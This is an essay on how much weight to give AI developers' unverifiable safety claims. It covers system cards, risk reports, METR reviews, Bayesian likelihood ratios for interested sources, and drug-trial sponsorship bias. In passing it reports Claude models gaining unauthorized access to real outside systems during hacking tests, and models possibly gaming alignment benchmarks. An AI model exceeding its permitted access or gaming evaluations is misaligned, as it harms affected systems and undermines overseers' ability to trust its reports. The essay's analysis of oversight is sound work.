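# How much to discount safety claims that AI developers make and outsiders cannot check

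## What developers claim, and why outsiders cannot check it

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, test how dangerous a model is, decide whether it is safe enough to sell, and publish documents describing the tests and the decision. Customers, investors and governments depend on these documents because the company holds most of the evidence. The documents are hard to use because the developer is an interested source, meaning a speaker who gains if the audience believes the statement. Many of its statements are also unverifiable claims, meaning the audience cannot check them with the access it has when it must decide something, such as whether to buy the product or regulate it. How much such a claim should change a reader's mind depends on the evidence and varies from claim to claim.

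### The documents

A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages and covers subjects from weapons knowledge to honesty. Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same model. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, "remains low".

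A safety framework is a developer's published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. In its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to testing its models regularly against thresholds of catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. One threshold is whether a model could stand in for the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI has two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026 and an earlier Preparedness Framework. The company wrote that the two together describe its practices and that they may define catastrophic risk differently.

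A risk report covers a developer's models as a group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including some unreleased ones. Its argument on misalignment is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to act without their overseers noticing), that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". The September system card then mostly records how the new model changes the August argument, which Anthropic said was hardly at all.

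### What stands in the way of a check

Outsiders can test some of these claims. Anyone with an account can try to break Fable's safeguards, and a researcher can rerun a public benchmark. They cannot check much of the rest because the evidence is confidential, the claim is about internal use they never see, it depends on a judgement with no agreed measure, or it is a promise about the future. Often several of these reasons apply to the same claim.

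Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, the numbers that make up a model and are adjusted in training. It describes its training data only as a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. This secrecy matters even when outsiders can reproduce a result. A model trained on near-identical tasks will score well on a benchmark without being more able in general, and outsiders cannot tell from the score alone whether this has happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had this problem when it examined the later Mythos 5.1 before release. The model did strikingly well on an AI engineering contest, and METR thought it plausible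 that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for such tasks.

The experts who tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help with biological and chemical weapons mostly used an earlier version that lacked its safeguards and is not available to the public. Here too, readers have to trust Anthropic's claim that this version is representative of the final one.

This secrecy is not a sign of guilt. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details are legitimately confidential. Publishing model weights, for example, would give them to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. But they point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations in-house.

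Internal use is even harder for outsiders to see, because they have no product to try. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) highlighted a model in the risk report, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic's staff already used heavily and that surpassed Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it. Yet some failures first appear during internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed, and that the company had paused access. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's disclosure that it had run without the filters that screen for bioweapons requests for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. The public learned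 of both problems because the companies reported them.

A developer can also be wrong about its own operations. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, raised the count to four. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. An ordinary gap in a hurried search is enough to explain the error in the July count, which no outsider could have corrected from public information.

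Other claims rest on judgements for which there is no agreed measure. One of Anthropic's danger signs is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of its own AI progress. In the September system card, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not caused this, mainly because staff had used the model extensively in daily work and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also tracks internal indicators of research speed, but it cut many of them from the public risk report as too sensitive, and it concedes that the indicators lag behind events.

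In May 2026, in a review that it later updated, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. By the autumn, METR had far better access and the disagreement had narrowed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations even for people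 who saw it unredacted.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reported METR's estimate of the speed-up as about 1.9 times and potentially up to 3, a range that includes the threshold of 2. Mowshowitz called threshold decisions of this kind "a function of vibes", but agreed with most of those in Anthropic's newest system card; the exception was the one on research speed.

When a company makes a promise, outsiders cannot yet check whether it will keep it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-level access and letting them publish without editorial control, subject to limited redactions. Anyone who had to decide then had only the promise to go on, though later events made some of it checkable. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety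 Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the first step at Anthropic in mid-October. A METR review published four days later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), still followed older terms. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Heavy redactions followed in November, and people can argue over whether those count as "limited".

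Whether a claim can be checked depends on who is checking it, and when. METR can check things that a customer cannot, and the customer must then rely on METR. How much a customer should trust the evaluator depends on what the evaluator saw. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out material deception. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice on the lowest level and described the upper two as not yet feasible. METR's review of Mythos 5.1 before release was a modest check. It rested mainly on benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview with one of the company's staff, and METR noted that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold. In the summary of the system card, Anthropic described the outside findings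 as "consistent with" its own assessment. That is accurate, but someone who read only the summary would probably imagine more checking than took place.

### Claims too vague to verify

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in September that many claims would be hard to check even if outsiders could see everything, because what companies say about losing control of AI is "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Forecasts are unreliable even a few months out, since nobody knows whether AI will suddenly accelerate its own development.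 Cotra also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

Some safety claims would be hard to check even with full access, and Anthropic's statement that the risk "remains low" is an example. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" until August, when it raised the rating in response to the hacking incidents, while adding that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. An auditor with access to all of the company's files could confirm that Anthropic holds this view for these reasons, but it is hard to see what the auditor could find that would confirm "low" rather than "very low". A year without a catastrophe would fit both ratings about equally well. More access would, however, let outsiders check the virology scores in the same system card. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, and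 someone with the right version of the model could rerun those tasks.

Cotra therefore wants less talk of verifying claims and far more concrete evidence, which investigators would publish as fully as possible. Scientists elsewhere would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge the hard questions for themselves. Cotra grants that intellectual property will limit this transparency. The November redactions suggest that the limit is serious, because the evidence that mattered most was largely what Anthropic did not want its rivals to see. Cotra's employer carries out the kind of investigation the essay recommends, so Cotra is an interested source too, and the argument has to rest on its reasons. It is strongest for loss of control and weaker for biology or hacking, where numerical tests exist. Even a vague claim can be informative, since the move from "very low" to "low"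 shows which way the company's own opinion changed.

### What the developer gains from being believed

Some safety claims are directly tied to revenue. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to all users because of strong safeguards against misuse, at $8 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $40 per million output tokens. A low risk rating can also save money, because a model's risk tier helps determine which protections Anthropic must develop before a broad release.

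Developers also make safety claims to investors. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company presented the sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Safety claims can also affect regulation, because a legislature that believes voluntary measures are working has less reason to impose binding ones. The Council on Foreign Relations article welcomes the September commitments as a start but calls on Congress to create a body that could enforce standards.

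A developer profits from calling its model safe whether or not it is, so it would likely say so in either case. Its reassurance therefore tells the audience less than the same words from someone with nothing to gain. But the developer's interest does not show that the claim is false. Anthropic had an interest in concluding that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with that conclusion after seeing extensive non-public data.

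### Two ways to be wrong

In her introduction to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote of the company's progress, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." How a reader should judge such a claim instead depends partly on their prior, the probability they gave to a proposition before hearing the claim. One reader may have watched several generations of Claude models come and go without disaster, while another may have just read about the four break-ins. If both then read that the risk remains low, they receive the same evidence but can reasonably reach different conclusions because their priors differ.

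A hospital or a ministry that believes a false safety claim relies on safeguards that do not hold, and people get hurt. Dismissing a true claim also does harm, but that harm is easier to overlook. The hospital goes without a tool that would have helped its patients, or a regulator sends its few inspectors to the wrong company. Brundage and colleagues make the related argument that weak outside scrutiny holds back confident use of AI where the stakes are high. A reader who adopts blanket scepticism, giving no weight to any developer's safety claim whatever its content or backing, avoids the first error but makes the second every time a claim is true. Which error is worse depends on the decision. A firm choosing software to draft letters can reasonably be more trusting than a government weighing bioweapons safeguards.

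Governments faced this choice in September 2026, when four leading American developers had just endorsed a possible pause in AI development after a series of hacking incidents. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported for Axios that hopes of quick action collapsed as critics made clear how little they trusted the companies. One reason for the distrust was that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing a share sale that observers expected to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. The investor Gavin Baker thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surely sincere in proposing new rules, but that the rules would also help Amodei's business in the long run. Officials including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", an attempt by leading firms to get rules that protect their lead.

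Sceptics also distrusted the people who might do the checking. They pointed Olson to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and to safety groups that employ former staff of the big developers and accept free use of their models. Olson thought the lack of trust would make swift oversight unlikely. Some people with Washington connections told Axios they were thinking of setting up their own evaluation groups.

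## How far a claim from an interested source should change your mind

A safety claim is evidence to the extent that the developer was more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. The probability that a model is safe, given the claim, is the prior probability that it is safe, times the probability of the claim if it is safe, divided by the overall probability of the claim. The probability that the model is dangerous has the same form and the same divisor. Dividing one by the other cancels the divisor and leaves

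posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A reader who gives a model an 80% chance of being safe, and so a 20% chance of being unsafe, has prior odds of 4 to 1. If the developer is twice as likely to say "safe" about a safe model as about a dangerous one, the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 8 to 1, so after hearing the claim the reader should be 89% confident that the model is safe.

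Nearly every developer with a safe model will call it safe, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is usually close to 1. The value of the claim therefore depends on the denominator, which is how often this developer would call an unsafe model safe.

### A ratio for an interested source

A developer with a stake in the answer might call a dangerous model safe because its tests missed the danger, or because it would have said so whatever they found. We can separate these possibilities by using three probabilities. The probability of candour, h, is the chance that the developer reports what its tests found. The miss rate, e, is the chance that the tests fail to detect a real danger. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that they flag a safe model as dangerous.

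If the model is safe, a candid developer says so unless its tests raise a false alarm, which contributes h(1 − f). A developer that is not candid says "safe" anyway, which contributes 1 − h. If the model is dangerous, a candid developer calls it safe only when the tests miss the danger, with probability he, and the other kind again contributes 1 − h. So

likelihood ratio = [h(1 − f) + (1 − h)] / [he + (1 − h)]

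This works only if "safe" means something definite, for example that a model's safeguards block nearly all requests for help with nerve agents. For a claim as vague as "the risk remains low", e has no clear meaning.

Suppose that 70% of models come from candid developers (h = 0.7), whose tests miss 20% of dangerous models (e = 0.2) and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones (f = 0.05). These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any company. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 models are safe. Candid developers made 560 of the safe models, and they wrongly flag 28 and call 532 safe. The other 240 come from developers that would say "safe" regardless, so 772 safe models are reported as safe. Of the 200 dangerous models, 140 come from candid developers, whose tests miss the danger in 28. The developers of the other 60 say "safe" anyway. In total, 88 dangerous models are reported as safe, mostly because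 their developers were not candid rather than because tests failed.

The reader therefore hears "safe" about 860 models, of which 772, or about 90%, really are safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.965 divided by 0.44, or about 2.2. A fully candid source with the same tests would have a ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.2, or 4.75, and would raise the reader's confidence that a model is safe from 80% to 95%.

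The discount is the share of the claim's weight that disappears because the source is interested. It makes sense to measure weight on a logarithmic scale, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds and their logarithms therefore add up. A ratio of 1, which changes nothing, then has a weight of zero, as it should. The discount is

discount = 1 − log(ratio for the interested source) / log(ratio for a candid source with the same tests)

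In the example, the claim carries about half the weight of one from a wholly candid source, so two such claims from unrelated sources carry about as much weight as one candid claim (2.2 squared is roughly 4.8). The table uses the same tests and 80% prior and varies only h.

| Probability of candour (h) | Likelihood ratio | Reader's confidence after "safe" | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80% | 100% |
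| 0.3 | 1.30 | 84% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 87% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 2.19 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 3.41 | 93% | 21% |
| 1 | 4.75 | 95% | 0% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the developer would have said "safe" regardless removes a fifth of the claim's weight. Less obviously, the discount also grows as the tests improve. If the miss rate were 1% instead of 20%, a candid developer's claim would have a ratio of 95, but at h = 0.7 the interested developer's ratio would rise only to about 3.1, a discount of 75%.

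### Ceilings, worthless claims and repetition

That last result reflects a limit on the ratio. Its top cannot exceed 1 and its bottom cannot fall below 1 − h, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − h), even if the tests are perfect. At h = 0.7 the limit is 3.3, which raises an 80% prior to 93% at most. To get past 93%, this reader needs either a reason to believe that h is higher or evidence that does not come through the developer.

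Better tests still help below the ceiling. Halving the miss rate in the example, from 20% to 10%, raises the ratio from 2.2 to 2.6. Halving the chance that the developer is not candid, from 30% to 15%, raises it to 3.0. On these figures, a company that wanted to be believed would gain more from the second improvement, though it might find better tests easier to arrange.

If h is zero, the ratio is 1, and the reader should ignore the claim and stay at 80%. "They would say that anyway" is a good reason to give a claim no weight, but people often treat it as a reason to believe the opposite. "Safe" would be evidence of danger only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that the developer was more likely to say "safe" about dangerous models than about safe ones. In this model, that happens only if candid developers' tests are worse than chance. Outside the model, it could happen in other ways, such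 as a company issuing reassurances mainly when it is in trouble, but a critic would need evidence of that pattern.

It is easy to mistake a repeated claim for new evidence. Suppose a developer calls a model safe in its system card, its chief executive says the same in an interview, and the claim appears again in a document for investors. Someone who multiplied the odds by 2.2 each time would reach 98% confidence. If the later statements only repeat the first, confidence should stay at the 90% reached after the system card.

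The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved the general point with the example of a guru and followers. A follower's agreement supports the guru's claim only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A follower who believes whatever the guru believes is equally likely to agree in both cases, so the agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who repeats the guru 40% of the time, regardless of the truth. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

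New tests are different from new statements, but their value is also limited when the same developer reports them. Suppose the developer runs an independent set of tests each time, and is either always candid or always says "safe". With the figures from the example, the ratio is 2.8 for two clean reports and 2.9 for three, but then falls to 1.8 by the twentieth. A candid developer with a 5% false-alarm rate would probably have reported at least one alarm by then, so twenty clean reports in a row start to suggest that the developer says "safe" whatever the tests show.

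An outside reviewer adds weight to a developer's claim because the reviewer can notice an error that the developer missed or hid. Goldman says the reviewer may reach a conclusion separately, such as by running different experiments, or may test the developer's reasons against objections the developer never considered. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument mostly tested the developer's reasons, because the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Such a review can catch bad reasoning, but it is much less able to catch a fact that the company left out.

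### When the claim itself is hard to believe

So far h has stayed fixed while the reader's opinion of the model changed. But an implausible claim also reflects badly on whoever makes it. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of Anna, who doubts that vaccines cause autism and sees a remote acquaintance endorse the claim online. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less and, if she had thought the acquaintance very reliable, also to move a little towards the claim.

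Merdes and colleagues compare two leading models of this double adjustment. In the simpler one, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose answers have no connection with the truth. A randomiser gives a positive report with probability a. Writing r for the listener's trust before the report and p for the prior probability of the claim, trust after a positive report is

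rp / [rp + (1 − r)a]

Trust rises if p is greater than a, meaning that the statement was likelier to come from a reliable speaker than from an unreliable one, and falls if p is less than a. Bovens and Hartmann usually set a at 0.5, as if the unreliable source tossed a coin. A developer that says "safe" regardless has an a of 1, so no report of safety, however plausible, can raise a reader's trust. The ceiling of 1/(1 − h) comes from this model with a set to 1. At 70% trust, the ratio is 3.3 for that developer and 5.7 for a coin-tossing source, so the direction of an unreliable source's bias matters a good deal.

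Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises Bovens and Hartmann for treating unreliable sources as randomisers at all. Setting a to 1 partly answers the objection because it describes a source with a constant bias, but real companies may slant some results and report others honestly.

Adding imperfect tests brings the calculation back to the earlier example. A reader who starts with 80% confidence that the model is safe and 70% that the developer is candid ends at 90% and 65% after hearing "safe". A sceptic who starts at 20% on the model and 70% on candour rises to 35% on the model and falls to 45% on candour. Both changes are right, but it would be wrong to then recalculate the same claim using 45% for candour, because that would count the claim's implausibility twice and leave the sceptic at 28% on the model.

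Hume described the same two-way pull in the eighteenth century, in *Of Miracles*. When a witness reports something extraordinary, our experience of honest witnesses gives us reason to believe it, and our experience of the world gives us reason to doubt it. Hume called the result a "mutual destruction of belief and authority". His examples include an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The accounts were true, but Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", so someone can weigh a strange claim correctly and still reject the truth.

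An implausible claim can still be credible. When a newspaper prints the winning lottery number, it reports an event with odds of millions to one against, and readers rightly believe it, because a newspaper that made a mistake would be very unlikely to print that particular number. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, examine a related effect, which they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Several independent witnesses to an unlikely story can inspire more confidence than witnesses to a likelier one, because people who were making things up would probably not have invented the same odd story. This does little to support AI developers' safety claims, since "our model is safe" is what an unreliable developer would be expected to say.

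Ordinary people seem to reason roughly this way. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, participants lowered their trust in a source after an unlikely report, raised it again as more sources agreed, and lowered it when they learned that the sources depended on one another.

Merdes and colleagues tested whether this habit leads to the truth by simulating agents who received ten reports from one source and revised both their belief and their trust after each one. Other agents kept their trust fixed at about two-thirds. Across 1,000 runs for each combination of settings, the agents who revised their trust were barely more accurate than those who didn't. They also failed to recognise a source that consistently lied, even when their model allowed for liars, as Erik Olsson's rival model does. Because they started with mild trust, they mistook the liar's consistency for reliability.

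These agents could judge the source only by their own uncertain opinions. A convinced optimist will trust developers who say their systems are safe, while a convinced pessimist will distrust them for the same claim, though neither has learned anything about the developers. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can build an accurate estimate of reliability from nothing. To do that, the listener needs to compare the source's past statements with what actually happened, which for AI companies means looking at their record of keeping commitments.

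### How much trust to start with

If reports alone cannot settle how far to trust a speaker, a listener needs a starting level of trust, and philosophers disagree about what it should be. Hume held that all confidence in witnesses comes from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", so a listener who had never found people truthful would have no reason to believe anyone. His reasons for suspicion include witnesses who contradict each other, are few, hesitate or protest too violently, or "have an interest in what they affirm".

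Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, replied in 1764 that people believe others by default. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) quotes his view that nature gave people a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. Reid thought that children believe everything until they are deceived, that adults keep much of this habit, and that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie.

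The modern versions of these positions are reductionism and non-reductionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require a listener to have positive reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, and those reasons cannot rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker without such reasons, unless there is reason to doubt the speaker or the statement. Reductionism seems to imply that a three-year-old should not believe a parent, or a traveller a stranger's directions to a hotel. But if non-reductionism is right, readers seem entitled to believe any anonymous blogger they have no particular reason to doubt. Some philosophers therefore combine the two positions and demand less of children than of adults.

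For developers' safety claims, the dispute between Reid and Hume matters less than it might appear, because followers of either need evidence about the particular speaker. Reid also wrote that lying is "never practised, even by the worst men, without some temptation", and a company with a product to sell has a temptation. A Reidian therefore has a reason to suspend the usual trust, which a Humean never extended. They may still disagree about how much evidence they need. A Reidian could start h fairly high and lower it because of the financial interest, whereas a Humean would want some evidence of candour before setting it much above zero.

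Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a more modest form of reductionism. Fricker calls the supposed right to trust any speaker "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating", but agrees with critics of reductionism that nobody can confirm from personal experience that testimony in general is reliable. A listener needs only independent grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular statement, and can sometimes get them. For an AI developer's claim, a reader might look at what the company stands to gain, whether it could plausibly know what it asserts, and how its earlier assertions turned out.

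Fricker also insists on separating the evidence a listener already has for a statement from the evidence that the speaker's assertion adds. In Bayes' rule, the first goes into the prior and the second into the likelihood ratio. Being sure on other grounds that a model is safe does not show that its maker can be trusted, and the maker's own claim that it is safe may add very little evidence.

One objection to Fricker is that people are bad at spotting falsehood, so watching for signs of dishonesty does little good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work in social psychology suggesting that listeners cannot reliably tell when a particular statement is false, though other researchers dispute this. The objection is weaker for written safety claims, because a reader has no face or voice to misjudge and can study incentives and methods instead.

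Goldman treats a speaker's interests as one of five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts. The others are the experts' arguments, agreement from further experts, assessments of their competence, and their track records. If one expert clearly has a distorting interest, the other has none, and the layperson has nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks they should trust the disinterested expert more. A speaker's interests are also fairly easy to find out. A customer who cannot judge a model's virology test can still see that the company is selling the model.

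Goldman points out that an interest can bias an expert's sincere opinion, and cites evidence that company-sponsored studies of cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions far less often than other studies. A developer whose staff always find a reason to explain away a bad result has a low h, even if all of them are honest. An interest can also lead a sincere developer to choose easier tests, which raises e. The discount defined above leaves out this second effect because it compares two sources with the same tests, so a reader who suspects that the tests were easier should raise e as well as lower h.

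Goldman's comparison works best when one expert is free of bias. Goldman recognises that a whole field can share a bias, for instance when researchers exaggerate their findings to attract funding, and that agreement within the field is then weaker evidence than it seems. Guerrero, who calls such situations "strategic expertise", asks what a listener should do when all the experts may have interests that differ from the listener's. AI is close to this case because the leading developers all gain from public confidence in AI. If five of them call their models safe, their claims are not five independent pieces of evidence.

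Goldman thinks laypeople can best judge experts by their track records, because some questions that only experts can answer today will be easy for anyone to answer later. Few people can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. Outsiders can likewise check whether a developer kept its promise to publish a report by March, but they mostly can't check a statement that catastrophic risk is low in this way.

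### Working with guesses

Nobody knows h, e or f for any AI developer, so a critic can fairly object that the formula makes a guess about a company's honesty look precise. Merdes and colleagues raise a form of this objection to Bayesian reasoning in general, which relies on people agreeing about the likelihoods. They also show that a listener's initial trust in a source still affects the conclusion as reports accumulate, if the listener considers all the reports together, as a fully consistent Bayesian would. With the tests from the example, a reader who starts at h = 0.1 gets a ratio of 1.1, and one who starts at 0.99 gets 4.6. More announcements from the same company will not necessarily bring these two readers closer to agreement.

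A reader often does not need exact figures. Suppose a reader is willing to say only that h is between 0.5 and 0.9, e between 0.1 and 0.4, and f between 0 and 0.1. The least favourable combination gives a ratio of 1.4 and the most favourable gives 5.3, so the claim raises a prior of 80% to somewhere between 84% and 95%. If a decision requires 80% confidence, the prior was already enough, and the claim does not lower it. If the decision requires 99%, the claim is not enough anywhere in the range, so it does not matter whether h is 0.6 or 0.8.

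The ceiling makes the second conclusion firmer, because it depends on only one guess. To go from 80% to 99%, a reader needs a likelihood ratio of almost 25. Even with perfect tests, that is possible only if the reader is at least 96% sure that the developer would have reported bad news. Few people could be that sure about a company they know mainly through its publications. The false-alarm rate is hardly worth estimating, because moving f from 0 to 0.1 in the original example lowers the ratio only from 2.3 to 2.1.

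Using ranges does not always help. Someone who allows h to be anything from 0 to 1 will learn almost nothing, and someone who wants a particular answer can pick a range that gives it. The prior is often a guess too. With the same ranges but a prior of 50%, the reader ends up with a probability between 58% and 84%.

Some decisions need a ratio inside the range. For example, a hospital that requires 90% confidence and has a prior of 80% needs a ratio of 2.25, which corresponds to an h of about 0.71 with the example's tests. That hospital would benefit from finding out whether the developer has published unwelcome results before, and how long it spent looking for them this time.

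## How far drug sponsors' results differ from independent ones

Nobody has measured how often AI developers call a dangerous model safe, but medical researchers have measured something similar for drug companies. These companies also have a stake in their results, and they pay for an estimated 70% of clinical trials. Outsiders can check the companies' results against those of governments, universities and rival companies, which sometimes test the same drugs. They can also check them against records at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which holds the results of trials that were never published in a journal.

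### The same drugs under different sponsors

Company-funded trials tend to favour the company's drug, but this alone does not show bias, because companies may fund better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders. The main sample was 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. All were randomised and double-blind, meaning neither the patients nor the people rating them knew who was taking what.

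Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, because a split at least this lopsided would turn up about one time in eight even if funding made no difference.

Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Oostrom measured a drug's lead over the placebo, or over the least effective drug if the trial had no placebo. The average lead was 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results varied across the groups of patients), and sponsorship added 0.17. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of coming out best in its trial by 28 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 39%. It increased apparent effectiveness by 39% for drug pairs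 that governments or academics had also tested, but by 83% where companies had paid for all the trials, as one would expect if each company's trials favour its own drug.

The 49% estimate is imprecise. The added 0.17 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.27, and it falls to 0.10 if larger trials are given more weight. For antipsychotics alone, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect tended to be larger for drugs that later sold well, perhaps because companies push harder for favorable results when more money is at stake, or because favorable results increase sales.

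Oostrom found that sponsored trials of a given pair of drugs were much like the others in dose, length and most patient characteristics. The differences that remained explained only about 4% of the effect, though the margin of error on that figure is very wide. Which trials were published mattered far more. When a company had a stake in a drug, a trial was noticeably more likely to be published if the drug did well, but the result made little difference when the company had no stake.

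To estimate how much of the sponsorship effect unpublished trials explain, Oostrom counted antidepressant trials on a public register and could find results for only 23% of them, which suggests that about three were missing for every one found. If three trials are missing for each unpublished trial in Oostrom's sample, adding them would halve the sponsorship effect. If three are missing for every trial in the sample, published or not, adding them would reduce the effect by about 90%. Both figures assume that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones in the sample. The rest of the effect could come from features of the trials that Oostrom could not observe, statistical noise, or manipulated data.

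### Checking the journals against the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its supporting trials with the FDA, state in advance how it will analyse them, and submit the results, favourable or not. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these records to check whether and how 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, were published. The table gives the paper's counts and likelihood ratios calculated from them.

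| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.2 | 0 | 0.04 | |

Of the 74 trials, 38 were positive, so a doctor who knew only that one of them had taken place should have given it a 51% chance of being positive. Journals reported 97% of the positive trials as positive, but also 31% of the others, so positive trials were 3.2 times as likely as the others to appear as successes. Only 3% of the positive trials went unpublished, against 61% of the others, a ratio of 0.04. Seeing a trial reported as a success should therefore have raised the doctor's estimate to 77%, and learning that it was never published should have lowered it to 4%. Non-publication was much stronger evidence than a favourable article, but a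 doctor could use it only if they knew the trial existed. Someone who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful.

The drug literature has the same ratio, about 3.2, as a source with perfect tests and a 69% probability of candour, but it was much less candid than that. Only three of the 36 disappointing trials (8%) were published as disappointing. The formula in the previous section assumes that a source lacking candour always says "safe", but drug companies could also publish nothing. A favourable article kept some value mainly because most of the bad trials went unpublished instead of being published as good ones.

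A drug can work even if some of its trials fail. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, all 12 drugs beat placebo. But the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so the journals overstated it by about a third. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 by the FDA's figures. Roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap therefore came from leaving trials out, and the other 0.04 came from how the articles presented the published trials.

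The 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as a success emphasised a different, favourable result. Nine left out the planned main result and two played it down. The favourable results may well have been accurate, but a trial measures many things and a few will look good by chance, so choosing which result to emphasise after the trial makes success easy to find.

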